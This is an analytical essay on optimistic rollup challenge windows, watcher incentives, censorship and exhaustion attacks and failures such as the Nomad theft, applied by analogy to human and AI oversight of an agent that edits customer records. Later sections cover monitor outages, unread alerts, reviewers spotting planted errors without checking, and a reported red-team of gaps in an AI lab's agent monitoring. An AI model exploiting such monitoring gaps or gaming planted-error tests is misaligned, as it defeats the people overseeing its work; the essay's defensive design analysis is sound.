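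The bigger risk is collusion. If all the watchers agree on the same made-up record, their proofs match and they collect bounties without doing any work. They can enforce the agreement with a contract that takes a deposit from anyone who breaks it, and Sheng and colleagues find that colluding this way pays better than honesty. They propose rewarding the first watcher who secretly reports the others and supplies the correct record. In their ten-watcher example, where settling a dispute costs 100,000 times as much as a check, the reward must be over 120,000 times the cost of a check. The operator pays it only if someone reports. The whistleblower's identity must stay secret, because otherwise the colluders could use their contract to punish the whistleblower.

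Ten operators on three continents tried the system on the test networks of Optimism and Base. It added almost no load to their computers, but claiming a bounty used about 380,000 units of gas, similar to exchanging tokens on a trading platform. To save work, the detailed record covered only one block in each reporting period, so the proofs could not show that a watcher had re-run the rest. The team also postponed the part of the watchers' software that manages alerts. The trial therefore tested whether watchers could prove their work with little computing and gas, but not whether they would stop a false result.

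### The Randomized Attention Test

In *Looking for Attention*, Lee (2025) proposes a simpler test. A rollup's proposer posts a fingerprint that is the root of a hash tree, computed by hashing two values together. In a small, random share of periods, the contract picks one watcher and gives it a limited time to supply those two values. A watcher that doesn't respond pays a penalty. If the watcher's values don't produce the posted root, either the watcher or the proposer has the wrong state, and a dispute begins.

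With $N$ watchers, a test in a fraction $\pi$ of periods and a penalty $F$, a watcher keeps checking as long as

$$c \le \frac{\pi F}{N}.$$

Lee assumes that a watcher's computer costs \$600 a month and that the proposer posts a result every ten minutes, so each check costs about 14 cents. With ten watchers and a \$498 penalty, the contract has to test one of them in about 0.28% of these ten-minute periods, or about once every two and a half days. Each watcher then faces a test about every 25 days. (Lee gives 74.7 days, which would fit a cost of \$200 a month.) A watcher that stopped checking would save \$600 a month and lose about as much in penalties, so a slightly higher penalty makes checking the better choice.

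Lee stresses that these penalties and test rates are low, but they account for only part of the cost. As with attention challenges, a penalty doesn't persuade anyone to register. Lee's model includes a standard fee for watchers, and ten watchers would together need at least \$6,000 a month to cover the cost of their computers.

A proposer might be able to influence the random draw so that no test occurs when it posts a false result. Lee argues convincingly that this wouldn't help, because watchers still have to stay ready for tests on all the honest results. Copying is a more serious weakness, because the correct answer is the same for every watcher and a lazy one could get it from someone else's computer, as long as that computer holds the rollup's state. The test also doesn't check whether a watcher can complete a dispute, which is a separate skill. Lee illustrates the difference with a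 configuration error on the Kroma rollup in 2024.

Concentrating checks on less trusted proposers can also save money. *OptiGame* (Khalil, Hasan and Rahman) gives each proposer a reputation score that watchers can use when deciding whether to challenge. The score may also help watchers who hesitate because they would lose their deposit if a challenge were mistaken. But a proposer could build up a good score before cheating.

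### Winning a dispute and earning little

Even a watcher that catches a false result may not get the reward. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes how a proposer can get most of its bond back. After an honest watcher challenges a false result, the proposer opens another dispute from a second account and deliberately loses to that account before the watcher's dispute is settled. The system still rejects the false result, but the reward goes to the proposer's own account. If the system pays a fraction $\alpha$ of the bond $B$ to the winner, the proposer loses only $(1-\alpha)B$, which is nothing when $\alpha$ is 1.

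A proposer without a second account can sell the victory instead. It sets up an auction in which watchers bid for a guarantee that their dispute will finish first, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Every watcher values the win at close to the full reward, so the bids come close to it too. If $n$ watchers' valuations are spread evenly over a range of width $\mu$ just below the reward, the winner keeps an average of $\mu/(n+1)$ and the proposer's expected loss is

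$$(1-\alpha)B + \frac{2\mu}{n+1}.$$

Suppose the bond is \$10,000, all of it goes to the winning bidder, and four watchers' valuations differ by up to \$100. The winner keeps about \$20 before subtracting the cost of taking part, and the proposer loses about \$40. More bidders reduce both amounts.

The bond then hardly deters anyone. A proposer that could gain \$1,000 from an uncaught false result and lose \$10,000 if caught would be deterred if watchers checked just over 9% of results. If it could lose only \$40, watchers would have to check over 96%.

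The auction may attract fewer bidders than Lee expects. In this example, all four bidders pay to take part, but each has only a one-in-four chance of winning the \$20 surplus, so watchers will join only if taking part costs less than \$5. Lee concludes that they will join if it costs less than the full \$20. The version with a second account doesn't need any bidders.

The first of Lee's two suggested countermeasures is to hold the reward in escrow until every dispute over the result has ended, then pay it by a fixed rule that considers who challenged first. The proposer would no longer gain by finishing a late dispute early. However, bots could copy an honest challenge before it reached the chain, as they did on the Rainbow Bridge, so watchers might need to send their transactions through private channels.

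The second is a commit-reveal protocol. In each period, every watcher posts a hash of its decision to challenge or not, combined with a random number, and reveals the decision only after the deadline. Because decisions stay hidden until then, watchers can't copy each other's challenges, and the system can divide the reward fairly among everyone who committed to one. The drawback is that watchers would have to pay for extra Ethereum transactions even when nothing is wrong.

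Neither countermeasure stops a proposer that plans ahead. It knows that its result is false before anyone else does, so it can use a second account to challenge first or to commit to a challenge along with the honest watchers. Destroying part of the bond is the dependable protection, and both Truebit and Ethereum's documentation recommend it, but it also reduces the honest watcher's reward. Lee notes that Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1% of the confiscated bond, although the rollup's governing body can award more. Challenging its own result would therefore save a proposer very little there, but a 1% reward also gives honest watchers little reason to keep checking.

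### Testing judgement with planted errors

Attention challenges, Proof of Diligence and the Randomized Attention Test can show, at most, that a watcher computed something. They work because everyone who does the computation gets the same answer and nobody can guess it. Reviewing an agent's decision to merge two Maria Lopez records produces no such answer. The company could ask the reviewer for a hash of both records, but that would only prove that the reviewer's software had opened them, not that the reviewer had noticed the two different dates of birth. To test that, someone has to plant a known error and see whether the reviewer finds it.

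Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 outputs and the company has planted errors in 2% of them. The reviewer sees 20 planted errors and catches 16, so the estimated detection rate is 80%. With only 20 errors, the estimate is rough. One standard 95% confidence interval, Wilson's, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$. This gives a range of 58% to 92%, so the reviewer may be missing one error in twelve or two in five. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either way would take around 250 planted errors, which means 12,500 outputs at the same rate.

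The detection rate also helps to estimate how many real errors there are, which was not possible with the data on YouTube disputes and insurance appeals. If the reviewer found eight real errors along with the 16 planted ones, there were probably about ten real errors in total, and the reviewer missed about two. Because the detection rate is uncertain, the total could be from nine to 14, and chance variation in which real errors the reviewer caught widens that range further.

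Anthropic's trial of permission prompts was a planted-error test of this kind. The large sample makes its 13.6% refusal rate fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. But each person was tested on only one command, so the results are almost no use for judging individual reviewers. Refusing a clearly dangerous command is also a different skill from spotting a subtly wrong merge.

Planted errors measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Suppose 15 of the 20 were wrong postcodes and five were bad merges, and the reviewer caught every postcode but only one merge, for a score of 16 out of 20. If half of the agent's real errors are bad merges, the reviewer will catch only about 60% of them all. A company can reduce this problem by copying errors that the agent has actually made and reporting a separate score for each kind, but it can't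 copy errors that nobody has noticed. This is a particular concern with AI reviewers, which may share the agent's blind spots.

If reviewers can recognise planted errors without checking the work, their score doesn't measure how carefully they check. For example, the planted errors might all arrive at the same time of day or involve customers who have never placed an order. A reviewer could then catch all 20 without reading the other 980 outputs, and a prize for each catch would encourage this shortcut. Truebit avoids the problem because its watchers initially see only a hash, so they can't spot any wrong answer without doing the computation. A reviewer of an agent's work sees the whole output, so each planted error has to look like a mistake the agent could plausibly make.

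The company should plant the errors itself, because a vendor could warn friendly reviewers. It should show the planted errors only to reviewers and not apply them to the live database, where a missed one could lock a real customer out of their account. Employees can be tested this way with a mixture of real and planted edits, but testing customers would mean sending them false notices about their own accounts.

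## What must keep working while the window is open?

A watcher can find a false result and still fail to stop it. A challenge succeeds only if the data is public, the watcher's computer is running, Ethereum accepts the challenge in time, the watcher can afford every round of the dispute, and the contract is able to decide it. These conditions, called liveness assumptions, must hold for as long as the window is open. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Arbitrum's current dispute protocol, assumes that Ethereum eventually processes every transaction correctly and that at least one honest party takes part. But "eventually" doesn't guarantee that Ethereum will process a challenge before the window closes.

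### The data and the watcher

Rollups post their transactions on Ethereum so that watchers can recompute the results. If only the operator held the data and withheld it, a watcher couldn't prove this to a contract. The operator could release the data just after the complaint, and the contract would have no evidence of who was at fault.

Ethereum's nodes keep this data for only about 18 days, according to Optimism's *OP-Challenger explainer*. This is normally enough, because each new dispute starts from the latest accepted result and covers about 3.5 days of blocks. But if no valid result has gone through for weeks, a dispute can reach back further than 18 days. A lone honest watcher without its own archive would then "most likely" lose, unless it found a copy within the 3.5 days on its clock.

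Watchers also have to maintain their software. In January and April 2026, Optimism released updates to its challenger program that every user was required to install, and the April update included security fixes. Without these updates, the program would have seemed to run normally but might have failed in a real dispute. Optimism offers a separate monitoring program that tracks every dispute from the past 28 days, which can help operators notice that a challenger has stopped responding.

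### Why many rollups chose seven days

According to L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, the window is long because it has to outlast an attack on Ethereum itself. Disputes take many rounds, but without interference the honest side can make all its moves in several hours.

Ethereum's validators lock up ether for the right to propose blocks and vote on which ones join the chain. Attackers who control a majority of that ether can keep any transaction off the chain. They can't take money from an ordinary account, because moving it requires the owner's signature. But they could post a false result on a rollup, keep every challenge out until the window closed, and withdraw the rollup's money. The remedy is a fork, in which honest users switch to a version of Ethereum that excludes the attackers.

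L2BEAT allows one day to detect the attack, five to agree on a fork and activate it, and one to play the dispute, though this split is more a judgement than a measurement. Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, in 2016, took six days. One reader replied that the fork to reverse the theft from the DAO, an Ethereum investment fund, took nearly a month. In an older forum thread, *Nearly-zero cost attack scenario on Optimistic Rollup*, a developer who had used a two-week window in a prototype also suggested waiting months or even a year.

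In a multi-round dispute, each side has its own clock, as in chess, so an attacker can't use up the honest side's time by stalling. Alvarez and colleagues set each clock to at least $C_{\max} + D$, where $C_{\max}$ is the total time for which an attacker can block honest moves and $D$ is the time needed to make them. The total matters because an attacker can split the blocking into short delays. In L2BEAT's example, the honest side has 35 moves to make in seven days, so delaying each move by about five hours would beat it. Seven days is therefore enough only if somebody can recognise such short delays as an attack within the first day.

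Arbitrum's window is 6.4 days by accident. According to *Stage 1 update*, its settings assumed a new Ethereum block every 13 seconds, and Ethereum later sped up to one every 12. The same post says the five-day minimum for less mature rollups ignores majority attacks and allows four days for network failures and one day for attackers who try to keep challenges out with bribes. The four days are eight times the 12 hours that Buterin suggested as an upper limit based on Ethereum's worst incidents.

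### Bribing the block builders

*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, written mostly by researchers at Offchain Labs, models an attacker who pays the builder of each Ethereum block to leave out the honest side's moves.

The window contains $T$ blocks, and the defender has to get $N$ moves into them, at most one per block. For each block, the defender offers the builder a tip. The attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out. Whoever wins the block pays its own bid, and the other side pays nothing. In the model, builders take the better offer without thinking ahead, since someone else will probably build the next block. The defender wins the dispute once it has won $N$ blocks. The attacker wins once it has won $T-N+1$, because too few blocks then remain for the defender to reach $N$.

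If the defender has a budget $D$ and the attacker has $A$, the attacker can guarantee victory exactly when

$$A \ge \frac{T-N+1}{N}\,D.$$

Suppose the defender offers $D/N$ in every block. It can afford to win $N$ blocks at that price, so the attacker has to match the offer in $T-N+1$ of the $T$ blocks. If the attacker can't afford that, it loses. If it can, it matches every offer up to $D/N$ and lets higher ones through. The defender is then paying more than $D/N$ for each move and runs out of money before its last one.

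A long window helps the defender because the attacker has to pay in almost every block, while the defender needs to win only one block per move. A week has about 50,000 blocks and a BoLD dispute needs at most about 60 honest moves, so the attacker needs about 832 times the defender's budget. Against an attacker willing to spend \$10 billion, roughly what it could steal from Arbitrum at the time, the defender needs about \$12 million, or \$200,000 per move.

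The same formula shows what a shorter window would cost the defender. L2BEAT's follow-up post, *Cont*, uses it to calculate how much a defender needs to get a single move through against the same \$10 billion. The table also includes the budget for a full dispute.

| Window | Budget for one move | Budget for 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | \$33 million | \$2.5 billion |
| 1 day | \$1.4 million | \$84 million |
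| 5 days | \$280,000 | \$17 million |
| 7 days | \$200,000 | \$12 million |

L2BEAT considered a rule under which the first challenge would extend a short window back to seven days. Undisputed results could then become final after one day, and a defender would need only \$1.4 million to make its first move. The defender would still need about \$12 million for the rest of the dispute, and it would not recover its tips even if it won.

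Some features of Ethereum help the defender. About 2% of blocks come from people who use the default software, which prioritizes transactions with higher fees. To keep a move out of one of those blocks, the attacker has to fill it with better-paying transactions, which costs about 60 times the defender's tip. This reduces the budget the defender needs to \$5.6 million. Under a proposed change to Ethereum, if each of 20 parties could put the move on a list for inclusion, the budget would fall to about \$600,000. L2BEAT doubts the \$600,000 figure because a bribed validator might skip the block.

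The model also leaves out some of the attacker's options. According to a reply to L2BEAT's post, the attacker could combine bribery with attacks on the defender's network connection. The attacker could also start more disputes, which increases $N$. If the defender had to make ten times as many moves, it would need about ten times the money.

### Outlasting an honest defender

In a resource exhaustion attack, the attacker posts many false claims from different accounts and accepts that it may lose the bonds. The honest side gets its bonds and most of its costs back after it wins, but it needs the money up front. If it can't pay for its next move, it loses. Donno (2024) pointed out in *Fraud proofs war* that this undermines the idea that a rollup needs only one honest challenger. In *Dave*, Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) therefore define "one honest player" by the resources available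 for defence instead of counting people.

The honest side can fight all the false claims at once, which takes a lot of money and computing power, or one at a time, which takes longer. Arbitrum's original protocol allowed each party only one dispute at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe how an attacker with several accounts could exploit this. One account posts a false result, and the others back the correct one, challenge the false one, and deliberately lose as slowly as possible. With $N$ accounts, the delay is about $2N$ windows, so ten accounts could hold up withdrawals for 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only approved parties take part.

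BoLD and the tournaments designed by Cartesi, a rival developer, prevent deliberate losses by making each claim cover every intermediate state. Anyone who backs the correct result then has only one valid answer at each midpoint, so honest watchers can share a claim and continue each other's moves even if they don't know or trust each other.

The OP Stack, the software behind Optimism and many other chains, runs all disputes at once and requires a bond for every move. The bonds rise from 0.08 ether for the first move to 60 for the deepest, and Optimism calculates that a dispute played to full depth ties up about 691 ether across both sides. Optimism also says honest challengers together need more ether than the attacker has. If they run out, a guardian with emergency powers can give them the attacker's bonds.

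BoLD also runs disputes in parallel, but requires much larger bonds to enter. Arbitrum recommends a bond of 3,600 ether to post a result, plus 555 and 79 ether for the two more detailed stages of a dispute. Watchers can pool money for these bonds. With bonds of this size and very high gas prices, an attacker has to spend \$6.46 for every dollar spent on defence. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would take a bond of a million ether. The entry bond also discourages people from starting disputes only to cause delay. A dispute opened at the last moment can stretch the total wait to 14 days. Arbitrum estimated that an extra week would cost the owners of the \$3.4 billion on its bridge about \$3.27 million in lost interest.

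Cartesi's latest design, Dave, puts claims into small groups and matches the claims in each group against each other, so the false claims mostly eliminate one another. Matches are short, and a claim that runs out of time loses the match but stays in the tournament. Dave eliminates a claim only after 21 losses, because an attacker who can block transactions for a total of one week can force at most 20 losses. Doubling the number of false claims adds only a little to the honest side's work.

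Cartesi's post *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* compares the systems when an attacker is willing to lose a million ether:

| System | Entry bond (ether) | Honest side's expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP Stack | 0.08 | 1,000,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD | 3,600 | 150,000 | 1 week |
| Cartesi's earlier tournament | 1 | 1 | 20 weeks |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 3 weeks |

This comparison comes from a competitor of the first two systems, and it sets Dave's theoretical properties against systems already in use. Victor Shoup, a co-author of the BoLD paper, answered it in *Fraud Proof Protocols*. Dave relies on a cryptographic proof for the last step of a dispute, and the deployed version of BoLD doesn't. Shoup calculates what a simpler BoLD would cost if it used such proofs too. Suppose the attacker has a budget $A$, each claim needs a bond $B$, and defeating one claim costs $P$. The attacker can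 post $A/B$ claims, so the honest side needs

$$\frac{A}{B}\,P + B,$$

which is lowest when $B = \sqrt{AP}$ and then comes to $2\sqrt{AP}$. With three million ether for the attack and 1.3 ether per claim, that is about 4,000 ether. Nehab and colleagues reach the same figure for this version, compared with about 465,000 for the deployed one and 10 for Dave. Dave therefore still has a large advantage on a fair comparison, but it is about 400 times cheaper instead of 46,000 times.

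Shoup also objects that delaying Dave is too cheap. A single false claim, with a bond of 3 ether, could add a delay of 1.75 days even if the attacker blocks no transactions. If everyone were trying to withdraw the million ether on Arbitrum's bridge, that delay would cost them about 240 ether in interest. In a later reply, Shoup estimated the cost at only 1.4 ether for ordinary withdrawals, so the bond would be high enough in a normal week, but not to protect someone withdrawing 100,000 ether, who would lose about 24 ether.

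Cartesi's priorities seem right for a system that holds other people's savings, because a delay of a few weeks is better than a theft. But Shoup also describes a way to avoid most of the trade-off. Once an attacker has made about ten false claims, the honest side could stop disputing each one separately and post one cryptographic proof of the entire result. This would cap its costs at about 1.8 ether, however many false claims there were.

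None of these defences works if the contract can't decide the dispute. On one chain, L2BEAT found that the dispute system relied on a program older than the chain's latest upgrade, so it couldn't resolve any dispute correctly. On another, the program crashed because the chain was missing from its built-in list of chains. Faults like these can go unnoticed until someone opens a dispute.

### The same failures inside a company

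All of these conditions also apply to the agent that edits customer records, where each edit becomes final after 24 hours.

The account manager can object to the Maria Lopez merge only if the log shows what the agent read. A vendor that keeps the log can omit entries or change them later. Storing a hash of each entry when the agent makes an edit would reveal later changes, but not entries that were missing or false from the start. The company's own mail and database servers should therefore record what the agent reads and writes. The 24-hour window shouldn't begin until that record is complete.

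Monitoring software can also go down or cover only some of an agent's work. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the AI evaluation group METR reported gaps in the coverage of the system OpenAI used in July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

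The harm from an outage depends on what the monitor does when it restarts. If it checks only new edits, it misses everything the agent did during the outage, however long the window is. If it resumes where it stopped, a six-hour outage still leaves at least 18 hours to object to each edit.

Even if the monitor works, its alert may go to a channel that nobody reads. The merge then becomes final even though the monitor flagged it within a second. The company could apply L2BEAT's idea here and let an alert extend the window until a person has looked at the alert. But false alarms would then delay good edits, so the company would have to keep false alarms rare.

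Even without an attacker, reviewers can run out of time, just as a rollup's defender can run out of money. At two minutes per edit, four full-time reviewers can read 960 edits a day. If the agent makes 1,000 a day, 40 become final unread. If the vendor doubles the agent's output, 1,040 do, which is more than half. A longer window helps reviewers catch up after one busy day, but if the agent always produces more than they can read, the extra edits still become final unread, only later. Rollups use bonds to make flooding expensive, but a company can stop the agent from making new edits while too many are waiting.

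Weekends cause a similar problem. If the staff work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, an edit made between five on Friday afternoon and nine on Sunday morning becomes final before anyone is back at work. An agent that works around the clock makes almost a quarter of its edits in those 40 hours. The attacker who targeted the Rainbow Bridge on a Saturday failed because the bridge's watchdogs were automatic. Where people do the checking, the company should measure the window in working hours. With an eight-hour window, an edit made on Friday evening would then become final at the end of Monday.

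The data manager who settles disputes needs a deputy to cover holidays. If someone objects, the system should keep the old records until the manager or deputy has ruled, even if the deadline has passed.

### When silence should count

Treating silence as consent makes sense if somebody would probably have objected to a bad result. Suppose 1% of edits are wrong and watchers catch 80% of those when they are working. If they raise no objection, the chance that an edit is wrong falls to about 0.2%. If the monitoring service was down and nobody else looked, the chance is still 1%, because nobody would have objected either way.

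One answer is a heartbeat, a signal that the watcher sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. The clock runs only while heartbeats keep arriving, so if they stop for ten hours, a 24-hour window closes after 34 hours. Each heartbeat should include the last edit the watcher checked, because the program may be running but no longer receiving edits. Only edits up to that point should count as watched. If a person has to read the alerts, they should also have to confirm that they are on duty. An occasional planted error can test the whole chain, from the log to the data manager.

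Rollup designers have looked for similar signals. In 2023, Felten proposed that a contract could detect majority censorship by counting missing blocks, since attackers who reject honest validators' blocks leave gaps in the chain. If at least 10% of validators were honest, more than 34 gaps in 688 places would be a warning. L2BEAT reports that the idea's proponents abandoned it in 2024 because of a possible attack. On an Ethereum research forum, SilentCicero proposed using check-ins to reduce the window from a week to a few blocks.

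Pausing the challenge window when the watcher is down lets anyone who can shut down the watcher prevent results from becoming final. A reader of L2BEAT's post raised the same concern about censorship detectors, which a weak attacker could use to freeze a rollup if they were too sensitive. The vendor might also complain that the company is holding the vendor's deposit because the company's own server is broken.

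A limit on the total pause would help, as long as the edit doesn't become final automatically when the limit runs out. After three days without a working watcher, for example, the company could send the edit to a reviewer for approval and release the vendor's deposit if the outage was the company's fault. For a merge of two customer records, the extra wait requires little more than keeping the old versions. If the agent had blocked a stolen account, undoing the block would be riskier, so the right default depends on the harm each choice could do.

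## What went wrong in deployed rollups?

Rollup developers have repeatedly found serious faults in their own dispute systems. In the rollup cases below, no attacker is known to have used a fault to steal money, and the harm to users was delay. The one large theft, from the Nomad bridge in August 2022, bypassed the challenge window.

OP Mainnet, Optimism's main rollup, held users' money for years without a working fault proof. It launched with a fault proof in 2021, but its developers soon dropped it after finding problems, according to cryptonewz (2024). Until June 2024, users had to trust the operators to post correct results, as The Block explains. OP Mainnet's record in those years is therefore evidence about its operators, not about how well challenge windows work.

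### The Nomad theft

Nomad ran a bridge, a service that locks a token on one blockchain and issues a redeemable substitute on another. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later brought a complaint against the company behind Nomad. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, Nomad advertised that its optimistic verification allowed "any single, honest watcher to prevent fraud".

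Nomad collected messages from one chain in a hash tree and relayed the tree's root to a contract on the other chain. According to *Nomad*, a thread by Odysseus, who worked on the system, the contract then waited for the challenge window to pass. Watchers were supposed to dispute false roots during this window. Afterward, anyone could prove that a message belonged to the tree and have the contract carry it out.

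The contract kept one table of the root under which each message had been proven and another of when each root's window ended. On Ethereum, an unfilled entry reads as zero, so an unproven message appeared to have the root zero. *Hack Analysis*, by gmhacker.eth, traces the fault to an upgrade on 21 April 2022, which listed zero as an approved root. The FTC's complaint adds that the fault arose when a code update on 21 June interacted with an existing entry of this kind. From then on, the contract treated any invented message as proven. It recorded the window for approved roots as ending at time 1, which on Ethereum means one second after the start of 1970, so the window for every forged message appeared to have closed 52 years earlier.

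On 1 August, the first successful transaction took tokens worth about \$2.3 million. Other people copied it, substituted their own addresses, and emptied the bridge within hours, taking about \$186 million. Nomad recovered some \$37.5 million, partly from people who had taken money to keep it from the thieves. The FTC puts users' losses at over \$100 million.

A longer window would not have helped, because watchers look for false roots and the thieves never posted one. A delay would have helped only if it had applied to the payments, as it does on a rollup. Even a one-day hold would have given Nomad time to react. According to the FTC, the company first heard of the theft from a social media user, and its lead engineers debated whether the screenshots were fake. Nomad had no switch to stop the bridge immediately, so the response depended on an engineer on a plane exchanging code snippets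 over chat, and Nomad shut the bridge down only after it was empty.

The FTC also alleged that the advertised guarantee was weak against the attacks it was meant to cover, and that an engineer had found 36 watcher wallets running low on funds. A watcher that can't pay transaction fees can't challenge anything. Nomad's company settled in December 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025).

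The June update was a response to a security audit. Tong writes in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* that the vulnerable code had not been audited, and that 15 of the 20 largest thefts on one industry list involved unaudited code. Odysseus recommends automatic alerts when a condition that must always hold is broken, such as a bridge never paying out more than users have locked up. Because the test has a yes-or-no answer, software can stop the system without waiting for a person. A company could set similar limits for its agent, such as stopping it if it closes more than 50 customer accounts in an hour.

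### Optimism's fault proofs and the Granite upgrade

About two months after OP Mainnet's fault proofs went live on 10 June 2024, and following three outside security audits, the Optimism Foundation switched the rollup to a fallback in which only a trusted proposer could submit results. Mofi, in *Upgrade Proposal #10*, set out the repairs, called Granite, on behalf of the developer OP Labs. According to Mofi, nobody had exploited the flaws and users' assets had never been at risk. The most important ones were:

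| Flaw | What could happen | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The final check received the wrong block number | An attacker could defeat a correct result for block 13 with a computation that ran on to block 14 | High |
| The simulated processor did not check the limits of its memory | A program could overwrite its own instructions | High |
| A caller could supply too little gas for a calculation | An error could replace the correct data, so the wrong side would win | Medium |
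| The contract could skip the period for challenging large inputs | An attacker could put false data into a dispute | Medium |
| The extra time for late replies was too short | An honest challenger could lose its bonds, although the right side would still win | Medium |

The auditors did not demonstrate an attack exploiting the memory flaw, and OP Labs thought one was infeasible. The wrong block number was more worrying because it could make an honest proposer lose. An honest party always wins the halving game, but only if the code implements that exact game, and this code let an attacker substitute a slightly different one. The skipped challenge period also resembled Nomad's bug, since in both cases a contract let something through because nobody had recorded a proper time or root for it.

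The system could also have failed without an attacker. The simulated processor had about 1.1 gigabytes of memory and never freed any, so it ran out on a test network and nearly did on the main one. Granite reduced how much chain history a dispute had to load.

The fallback cancelled all pending withdrawals, so someone who had started one six days before the upgrade waited 13 days in total. The upgrade took effect on 11 September 2024 and let outsiders submit results again.

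OP Labs had not required an audit of the dispute code because it classed a failure there as a risk to service and reputation, not to users' money. It also chose not to have outsiders review the fixes. One voter in Optimism's governance forum wrote that they could not judge such a technical proposal and would trust the auditors and developers, although the auditors had not reviewed the fixes. Another objected that if bugs often force a rollup into its fallback, its security depends mainly on the honesty of its council, which defeats the purpose of having fault proofs.

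OP Labs reasoned that its emergency powers, which auditors had reviewed, would stop a false result even if the dispute code failed. A role called the Guardian can pause withdrawals, void a dispute, or switch to the fallback. The Optimism Foundation exercises these powers as Deputy Guardian, and the rollup's Security Council can remove it from that role. Granite added the power to reset the starting point for new disputes, but only to a result the dispute system had already found valid.

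This reasoning is sound as engineering, provided somebody notices the false result. But users now need the Foundation to be alert and honest, as well as one honest watcher.

### More bugs in 2025 and 2026

Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes two later bugs in how disputes handle heavy calculations. The simulated processor is too slow for some calculations, so Ethereum does those directly and passes back the answer. If the input is too large for one Ethereum transaction, no answer arrives and the dispute program fails. In one bug, an attacker could attach a huge input to a calculation that would ignore most of it. The other bug arose when Ethereum introduced a new limit on transaction size. It affected only test networks, but it shows that a dispute program can stop working without anyone changing it.

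The next faults were in Kona, a program that rebuilds a rollup's blocks from the data on Ethereum. L2BEAT's *BOB* reports that the rollup BOB had to update its proof system on 5 December 2025 because of a bug in this process, and that someone resolved one result by hand. On 27 January 2026, auditors found three ways Kona could rebuild a chain that differed from the real one. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026) explains that Kona was only a backup at the time for chains using Optimism's software with open fault proofs, so no funds on those chains were at risk. Optimism gave the fixes to chain operators privately in February and published them on 26 March.

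Another live chain, Celo, did depend on Kona. It replaced its dispute contract on 28 April, a month after the fixes became public, to repair two of the flaws (Celo, 2026). One let whoever posted the chain's transaction data make honest proofs fail. Because of the other, the program started from a blank value instead of the last agreed result, so a dishonest proposer could prove a false result from a false starting point. Exploiting either flaw required a privileged role on Celo, which limited the danger, but a fault proof exists largely to protect users from the people in those roles.

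Optimism says it assumes its dispute code has bugs. It relies on monitoring, on the power to void disputes or return to a trusted proposer, and on an "air gap", a delay between the end of a dispute and when anyone can withdraw money based on the result. The delay was 3.5 days in the design that Base later replaced, according to Base's documentation. The air gap is in effect a second challenge window in which only the Guardian can act.

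Optimism also argues that attackers have little reason to try. An attack that needs a full-length dispute ties up about 300 ether in bonds, which the attacker loses if the Guardian voids the dispute. But the bond is small compared with what a large rollup holds. The condition for deterring a cheating proposer applies here too: the chance of stopping it must exceed $G/(G+B)$. If an attacker with a working exploit could take 100,000 ether, then

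$$\frac{100{,}000}{100{,}000+300} \approx 99.7\%.$$

The Guardian would therefore have to stop more than 99.7% of attempts for the attack to lose money on average. It may well do so, since monitoring software can easily spot a wrongly resolved dispute and 3.5 days is a long time. But then almost all of the protection comes from the Guardian rather than the bond.

### Base's move to proofs

Base had used fault proofs since October 2024, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. In May 2026, its Azul upgrade replaced them with the current system, which requires at least one proof for every result. This is usually a hardware attestation, a signature from a sealed processor. Base's *Proof System* explains that the processor runs in Amazon's cloud and that the signing key never leaves the processor. The alternative is a zero-knowledge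 proof, which is purely mathematical.

Anyone can use a zero-knowledge proof to overrule a false attestation and collect the proposer's bond. A challenge takes one proof instead of dozens of moves, so challengers are harder to exhaust or keep out. If two proofs contradict each other, the contract raises an alert and disables the prover responsible, so the system can respond to some bugs without waiting for a council.

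Base allows a one-day wait for withdrawals when both kinds of proof agree, but few withdrawals qualify. Base says zero-knowledge proofs are costly to generate, so it shortened the wait for results with a single proof instead. Zero-knowledge proofs have become cheap enough to settle a dispute, but not to attach to every result, so Base still saves money as other optimistic systems do, by leaving the expensive check until someone objects.

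The window now has the narrower purpose of giving people time to detect and disable a faulty prover, according to The Block's *Base targets June 25 mainnet launch for Beryl upgrade*. Base says this is why the window can keep getting shorter. Base aims to prove every result mathematically and make withdrawals almost instant. If it succeeds, the long wait will have been a temporary substitute for affordable proofs, at least for rollups.

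For now, users have to trust the hardware. Base acknowledges that this means trusting a company such as Amazon or Intel, and that attackers with physical access can break into some sealed processors. The new code can also fail. Before the launch, Base held a public audit competition on Immunefi, where reports described ways the system could accept a forged result or reject a valid challenge.

The right to submit results can also go unused. On 8 and 9 October 2026, L2BEAT recorded more than 23 hours without a new result on Base, although anyone can submit one with a zero-knowledge proof. A new result normally arrives every 48 minutes.

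Scroll, a rollup that already proves its results, failed in a different way in August 2025, when a bug stopped its prover from proving valid results. According to the Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08* (2025), withdrawals were late, but no funds were at risk. In February 2026, the council repaired another bug that could have stopped results from becoming final. Users notice when a prover breaks in this way because nothing becomes final, but a broken dispute process in an optimistic system can go unnoticed because results keep becoming final on schedule. Proof systems can also fail in that more dangerous way if a bug lets them accept a false proof.

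Most agent work has no comparable proof to switch to, because proving that an agent ran as stated doesn't show that it did the job well. Under a rule like Base's, two such proofs would make the mistaken Maria Lopez merge final sooner without catching the mistake.

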